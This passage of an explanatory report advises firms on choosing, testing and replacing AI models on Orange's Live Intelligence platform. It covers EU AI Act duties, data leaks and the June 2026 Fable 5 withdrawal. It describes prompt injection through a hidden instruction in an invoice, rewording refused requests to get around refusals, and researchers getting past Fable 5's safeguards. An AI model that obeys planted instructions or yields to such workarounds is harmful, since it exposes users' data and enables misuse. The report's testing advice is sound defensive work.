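This is progress, but it falls far short of certifying that a model is free of security flaws and bias. The method compares two models, so it is poor at revealing a fault that both have. It examined one part of relatively small models as they processed ordinary web pages and chats, and could easily have missed a trigger that never appeared in that text. It also raises false alarms. For comparison, the researchers ran an older version of the method, which found only one broad pro-Party pattern in Qwen where the new one found several, so a later version may find something that this one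 missed.

Anthropic employs some of the researchers behind both studies and competes with all five Protected Mode developers, which is a reason to want outside confirmation. That should be possible, because both teams released their code and other researchers can download the same models.

Few of Orange's customers could do this work themselves. They benefit from open weights because other people may inspect the model and publish what they find. A customer needs the model's exact name and version to use those findings.

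### Which safeguards pass to the host

A developer that runs its own model can filter requests and answers, look for patterns of misuse, block an account, and replace a faulty model for everyone at once. These protections are separate from the weights, so another company that downloads the weights gets the results of training but not the protections.

Whether a model answers a question can depend on the service used to reach it. In Spörer's test, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, refused 20 of the financial questions as "high risk" when he sent them to it directly, but Kimi answered all of them when he sent them through an intermediary. A customer using Qwen on Orange's machines likewise avoids any filter on Alibaba's own service. This may make political questions easier to ask, but it also removes any safeguards against misuse on that service.

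OpenAI says that before releasing gpt-oss, it removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. It then trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. It also trained versions to specialize in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that even these did not reach the level it classes as high risk. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method.

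Those tests were about catastrophic misuse. A company using an agent faces more ordinary problems, such as a supplier's invoice with a hidden instruction to forward the last ten contracts. OpenAI's training may make gpt-oss less likely to obey, but Orange and the customer control the connectors, so they have to make sure obeying would do no harm.

Refusal training alone is also weak protection against misuse. Liu and colleagues used a program to reword requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and the models then complied in 75 per cent of cases. Claude and Gemini were much harder to get around. Colville and colleagues used simple tricks in English to get instructions for making weapons from Qwen2.5-7B, although the newer Qwen3 model resisted many of them. A company that wants to stop employees or outsiders from misusing a chatbot needs filters and monitoring around the model.

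The host also has to decide what to do with gpt-oss's reasoning, the text the model writes before its answer. OpenAI didn't train the models to make this text look acceptable, because that might teach them to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI advises hosts not to show users the reasoning, which can contain false or harmful material, but hosts can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

Model files in some older formats can run hidden code when a server opens them, whereas the newer safetensors format holds only data. The host should compare each file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published, and keep the software that runs the model up to date.

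Orange's publicly known safeguards are the audit by Orange Cyberdefense, the misuse checks described in its privacy notice, and its selection of models. Customers can also monitor how well their agents perform, according to Smart Customer Service, a trade publication.

None of this explains how Orange tests a model before adding it to Protected Mode, or whether it filters requests and answers there. An audit of the platform could cover logins, storage and connectors without testing Qwen's answers. A dashboard could show that an agent finished 500 tasks cheaply, but not that 20 of the answers were slanted. Customers should ask Orange for each model's test results, a description of its filters, and the name of whoever responds to problems with a model.

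### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts most of the duties for a general-purpose model on its developer. Since 2 August 2025, the developer has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. For models released before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The original Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3 qualify for this extra time, but gpt-oss doesn't because OpenAI released it three days after the rules took effect.

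A developer that publishes a model's weights, design and usage information under a free and open-source licence is partly exempt. It doesn't have to supply the technical documentation or appoint a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Models under Apache 2.0 can qualify, but Gemma 3 may not, because Google's terms prohibit some uses.

The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack, even if anyone can download it.

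The law doesn't require developers of smaller open-weight models to test them for political slant or insecure code, and it entitles Orange to less documentation than it would for a closed model.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic were on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Alibaba and LightOn were not, though companies can sign later. Alibaba has to obey the Act whether or not it signs, and a signature doesn't certify any particular model.

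Running a model unchanged doesn't make Orange its developer, but retraining it substantially could give Orange some of the developer's duties. Orange also has duties as the supplier of an AI system. For example, it must make clear to people using a chatbot that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule applies even if the chatbot uses open-source models.

However, Colville and colleagues point out that people in the EU could use a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model. Orange names the developers to its customers, but people who use those customers' chatbots may never see the names.

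The customer's own duties depend on how it uses the model. Ranking job applicants, for instance, is a high-risk use with much stricter rules, and a company that adapts a general assistant to do this can take on a supplier's duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a company planning such a use should check which dates now apply.

### An acceptance checklist

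A company should decide what counts as a pass before testing, run the tests inside Protected Mode, and repeat them whenever Orange changes the model.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Get the model's exact name, version and file fingerprint from Orange | Which published tests apply, and whether the files match the developer's | Whether the developer built in something harmful |
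| Ask sensitive questions in French and English, changing only the country | Slant on those subjects in those languages | Slant on subjects or wordings left out of the test |
| Scan code written for the company's usual tasks | How often the model makes mistakes that the scanner recognises | Flaws that the scanner misses |
| Add irrelevant details to half of the coding requests | Whether those details make the code worse | Whether some other detail would |
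| Hide instructions in documents that an agent reads | Whether the agent follows them, and whether its permissions limit the harm | Whether it would resist a new kind of attack |
| Look for independent studies of the model's weights | Behaviours that researchers have found so far | That no others exist |
| Ask Orange for its filters, monitoring and test results | What Orange does and is willing to put in writing | How well it works, unless an outsider has tested it |
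| Check the licence, the training summary and the code of practice | Which legal duties the developer has and which commitments it has made | Whether the model is fair or writes secure code |

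## How to divide work between the two modes and prepare for changes

A company using Live Intelligence should decide which documents may go into each mode before choosing its preferred model. Some documents can't go into either. For the rest, the company has to rely partly on its employees to follow the rules, since anyone with access to both modes can copy text from one to the other. It also needs a plan for losing a model, because a government, a developer or Orange can take one away.

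### The order of the decisions

The company should classify its work, rule out any mode that would break a law or a contract, choose among the models that remain, assign access, and then review the arrangement regularly. Classification comes first because a team that starts from its favourite model will be tempted to call its documents harmless so that it can use that model.

Classification has to cover the task as well as the document. Asking how termination clauses usually work reveals nothing about a customer, but uploading the customer's contract reveals names, prices and terms. The answer needs the same classification as the most sensitive text that went into it, so a summary of a confidential contract is confidential too.

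The company rules out modes by checking them against the law, its promises to customers, its own policies and Orange's current terms. Sometimes this excludes only one model in a mode. For example, Anthropic requires prompts and answers for its "covered models" to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them (Anthropic, *Covered Models*). These models include Fable 5.1, and a customer needs Anthropic's express permission for an exception (Anthropic, *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*). Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the storage rule (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, 2026).

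Orange hasn't said whether Open Mode includes a Fable model. If it does, Anthropic or a cloud company could keep conversations for a month even if Orange keeps no data. A customer who relies on Zero Data Retention should ask whether the promise also binds the model's developer and the company hosting it.

Only then does the company run its trial and acceptance checks, and only on the models that are still allowed.

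### An example with three kinds of document

A hypothetical engineering firm with 500 employees writes public marketing copy and holds customer contracts that contain personal data. It also works on a public project whose contract requires the documents to stay in a SecNumCloud-qualified service.

| Documents | Protected Mode | Open Mode | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public marketing copy | Allowed | Allowed | Whichever model writes best |
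| Customer contracts with personal data | Allowed if Orange's terms and the customer's contract permit it | Possibly lawful, but more companies handle the data | Protected Mode |
| Documents that must stay in a qualified service | Not allowed | Not allowed | Neither mode |

The firm can choose a model for marketing copy on quality alone, and if it prefers Claude, it will use Open Mode. But copy isn't public until the firm publishes it, so a draft about an unannounced product belongs with the confidential work until launch day.

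The GDPR may allow a firm to use Open Mode for customer contracts, because a European host can process personal data lawfully under the right agreement. The firm's own promises may be stricter. For example, a confidentiality clause might forbid the firm to share the contract with subcontractors without permission, which could exclude even Orange until the customer agrees. Where both modes are lawful, Protected Mode is more cautious because fewer companies handle the text. Contracts often contain bank details, so the firm should also check whether Orange still forbids users to enter banking data.

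The project documents aren't suitable for either mode, because Protected Mode has no SecNumCloud qualification and Orange has reported none for Open Mode. Choosing a different model or access setting doesn't change this. The project team shouldn't paste even one page into either mode or connect an agent to the project folder, and it would need the client's agreement to upload even a version with the names removed.

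If the client agrees, the firm could store and edit these documents in Live Collaboration, the office suite that Orange Business runs on qualified infrastructure. If the team needs AI, the firm could rent qualified servers with graphics processors, such as Cloud Avenue SecNum Dynamic, and install an open-weight model itself. It would then have to run and secure the software, and ask the client whether a qualification that covers only the infrastructure is enough. For a small team, working without AI may well be cheaper.

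### Who gets which mode

Since the customer decides which employees get each mode, the firm can limit how many can switch between them with one click. Suppose it gives 45 marketing employees Open Mode, 445 others Protected Mode, and ten account managers both, because they write campaign texts and contracts. Only those ten can switch, and the firm can train them properly. The project team can use Protected Mode for its other work. But the access setting that Orange describes applies to people, not documents, so it won't stop a team member from uploading the wrong file.

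Giving everybody both modes would let an engineer with a harmless question use the strongest model available, and turning on Protected Mode costs nothing extra. But any of the 500 employees could then pick the wrong mode. A firm that is unsure can start with the narrow arrangement and widen it when employees show that they need more, because withdrawing access later is harder.

### How information can still get out

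The simplest leak is copy and paste. An account manager gets a dull summary of a customer contract in Protected Mode, pastes it into Open Mode and asks Claude to improve it. The customer's data has now left Orange's environment, even though every setting worked as intended. The firm can't spot this from usage figures, which show only two ordinary conversations. If each contract has a reference number and an authorised person can search the platform's history, the firm can look for those numbers in Open Mode. French employers must tell staff before monitoring them this way. The search will miss excerpts without the number, so the firm should also ask the ten account managers what they do when an answer isn't good enough.

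Web search can send data out without anyone copying it. Orange Business lists web search among the platform's features but doesn't say whether it works in Protected Mode. Typically, the model writes a short query and the platform sends it to a search service. If an employee uploads a contract and asks whether the customer is in financial trouble, the query will probably contain the customer's name. To test this, the firm can upload a dummy contract with an invented customer name that appears nowhere else, ask a question that calls for a search, and ask Orange for the outgoing query. If Orange can't show what left the platform, the firm shouldn't allow web search for confidential work.

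A connector can have the same effect when an agent writes to another system. An agent in Protected Mode might read a contract in France and save a summary in a sales database hosted by an American company. The summary then leaves France even though inference took place there. Before approving a connector, IT should note where the other system stores data and whether the agent can write to it. To find a past leak, the firm has to search the other system for records the agent created, because the conversation history may look normal.

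Employees may also rebuild an agent in the wrong mode. Agents don't carry over between modes, so someone who wants Claude to sort contracts has to rebuild the agent in Open Mode, and will probably copy the instructions and upload the same example contracts. Teams can share agents in the Portal, so one person's mistake can spread to a whole department. IT may notice two agents with similar names, or a request for an Open Mode connector to the contracts folder. Refusing the connector stops the regular flow of documents, but employees can still upload them by hand.

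Strict rules can also drive employees away from the platform. If the permitted model keeps misreading contracts, some employees will paste them into a free chatbot, the habit Orange Business designed Live Intelligence to replace. This is probably the worst of these leaks, since the firm has no agreement with the chatbot's provider and no record of what they pasted.

The Console, the platform's tool for IT staff, can show that use has fallen, but the drop may have an innocent cause. At Orange, 100,000 people had connected to Live Intelligence by July 2026 and about 60,000 used it each month, according to Fierce Network, so many people with access don't use it regularly. A drop in one team whose workload hasn't changed is stronger evidence that staff have moved to outside chatbots, especially if the firm's network logs show more visits to those sites. Blocking the sites won't help much, because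 employees can reach them on their phones. The firm should find out which tasks the model fails at and offer a better permitted model, or let staff use Open Mode with names and figures removed where contracts allow it.

### When Anthropic had to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

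The order arrived at 5.21 pm in Washington (11.21 pm in Paris). It covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls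 against a specific frontier AI model.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A company that had just moved an agent to Fable 5 could therefore have switched it to Opus, provided someone was available to do it. Live Intelligence customers may have lost nothing, because Orange's February rates covered the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Orange hasn't said that it offered Fable 5 in June.

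On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A company that uses Claude through Orange could wait longer, because the host has to restore the model before Orange can.

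The restored Fable 5 also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding, and some users complained of worse results in coding and biology. A company that restarted its old agent on 1 July without testing it would have been running a somewhat different product.

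Vincent Garnier of Orange Business told Fierce Network that the withdrawal had made Live Intelligence more valuable, because companies realised they might have to switch models quickly. He argued that having a catalogue of models on one platform makes switching easier. That is plausible, but Garnier was promoting his own product and gave no sales figures. The published customer numbers do not show a jump in demand either. Fierce Network reported 150 business customers in July, and Constantin reported "150-plus" in November. Both figures are rounded, so there could have been a modest increase.

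Having several suppliers protects a customer less if one government has power over most of them. Three of the four developers in Open Mode are American. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the US government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. A customer who replaces Claude with a GPT model will still have a working model if Anthropic has a technical failure, but perhaps not if the US government restricts advanced models in general. A Mistral model, or a downloaded model in Protected Mode, would be a more independent backup.

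### What a copy of the weights protects against

The June order took effect at once because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the machines that ran the models. If the developer of a model that Orange runs itself received a similar order, Orange's copy would keep working, and the developer couldn't add a filter to it overnight. American authorities might still pressure Orange through its business in the United States, but they would have to deal with Orange separately.

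Orange's copy of a model doesn't entitle it to later versions. The developer may keep those closed, or a government may forbid their release. Orange also needs chips. American companies design most of the chips used for large AI models, and the US government already restricts exports of the most advanced ones to some countries. If it extended those limits to France, Orange's existing chips would continue to work, but Orange might be unable to replace broken ones or add capacity for a larger model.

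Finally, Orange itself can drop a model. It updates the line-up regularly, and it might remove a little-used model to free chips for a popular one. A customer with the right hardware could download an open-weight model and keep using it, but would have to rebuild the document search, agents and connectors around it. Customers may not have that option with a model that Orange obtained under a private agreement. Customers should ask Orange for a contractual notice period long enough to test and install a replacement.

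A firm that uses both modes still depends on Orange. Open Mode's models run elsewhere, but employees reach them through Live Intelligence, so a failure of that platform could make both modes unavailable. The firm should keep its own copies of prompts, agent instructions and source documents.

### How to rehearse a replacement

A replacement drill starts with tasks from the original trial. The firm keeps about 100 of them, including the hardest, along with the rules for marking the answers. For every important use, it records the model's exact version, the mode, the instructions, the connectors and the latest test result.

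After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to also look for indirect uses of a model, such as a sales tool that calls it in the background. The firm also warned about aliases, which are names that point to a model's current version, and about automatic fallbacks to another model. Fable 5 users get a notice when Opus 4.8 handles a blocked request, but a person might not see it when an agent makes the request. The company's records should therefore show which model produced each answer, if the platform provides that information.

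Every three months, and whenever Orange changes the available models, the firm runs the same tasks on a backup model. The backup has to meet the same legal and contractual requirements as the original. Contracts that the firm has restricted to Protected Mode can't move to Open Mode during an outage, so they need a backup within Protected Mode. For public marketing copy, a model in the other mode is a good backup, but somebody has to set up the agent and its connectors there.

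How much to prepare depends on how much extra work a stoppage would cause. Suppose an agent sorts 200 messages a day, which would take employees three minutes each, or ten hours in total. If a backup model gets a quarter of the messages wrong and employees spend 2.5 hours a day correcting them, it still saves 7.5 hours a day. Building and testing the backup agent takes one person two days, or 16 hours.

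The June withdrawal lasted 12 French working days. With a backup built in advance, the firm would have saved 12 × 7.5 − 16 = 74 hours. If it had started building on the Monday morning, it would have saved 10 × 7.5 − 16 = 59 hours. Building early therefore saves only 15 more hours, and wastes 16 if the model never disappears. That isn't worthwhile for an agent that sorts mail. It makes much more sense for one that handles urgent orders, because two days without the agent could lose the firm customers. The firm should therefore keep test tasks and records for every important agent, but build a complete backup only for those it can't do without for a few days.

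It should set the conditions for switching in advance, because on 12 June nobody outside the negotiations could have known how long the withdrawal would last. These conditions might suit the 500-person firm:

| What happens | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| A model is unavailable for four working hours | Moves urgent tasks to the backup and does the rest by hand |
| A model is unavailable for two working days | Starts building backups for the other agents |
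| Orange announces that it will drop a model | Tests the replacement at once and switches a month before the deadline |
| A new version passes fewer than 80 of the 100 tasks | Keeps the old version if Orange still offers it, or uses the backup |
| The storage period, host or developer's terms change | Stops sending confidential documents until someone has checked the new terms |
| The original model returns | Repeats the tests before switching back |

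The thresholds are examples, and a firm should adjust them according to how much harm a wrong or late answer would do. It should also name one person who can order a switch, and a deputy to cover nights and weekends. In June, staff in Paris would have had to deal with the withdrawal late on a Friday night or wait until Monday.
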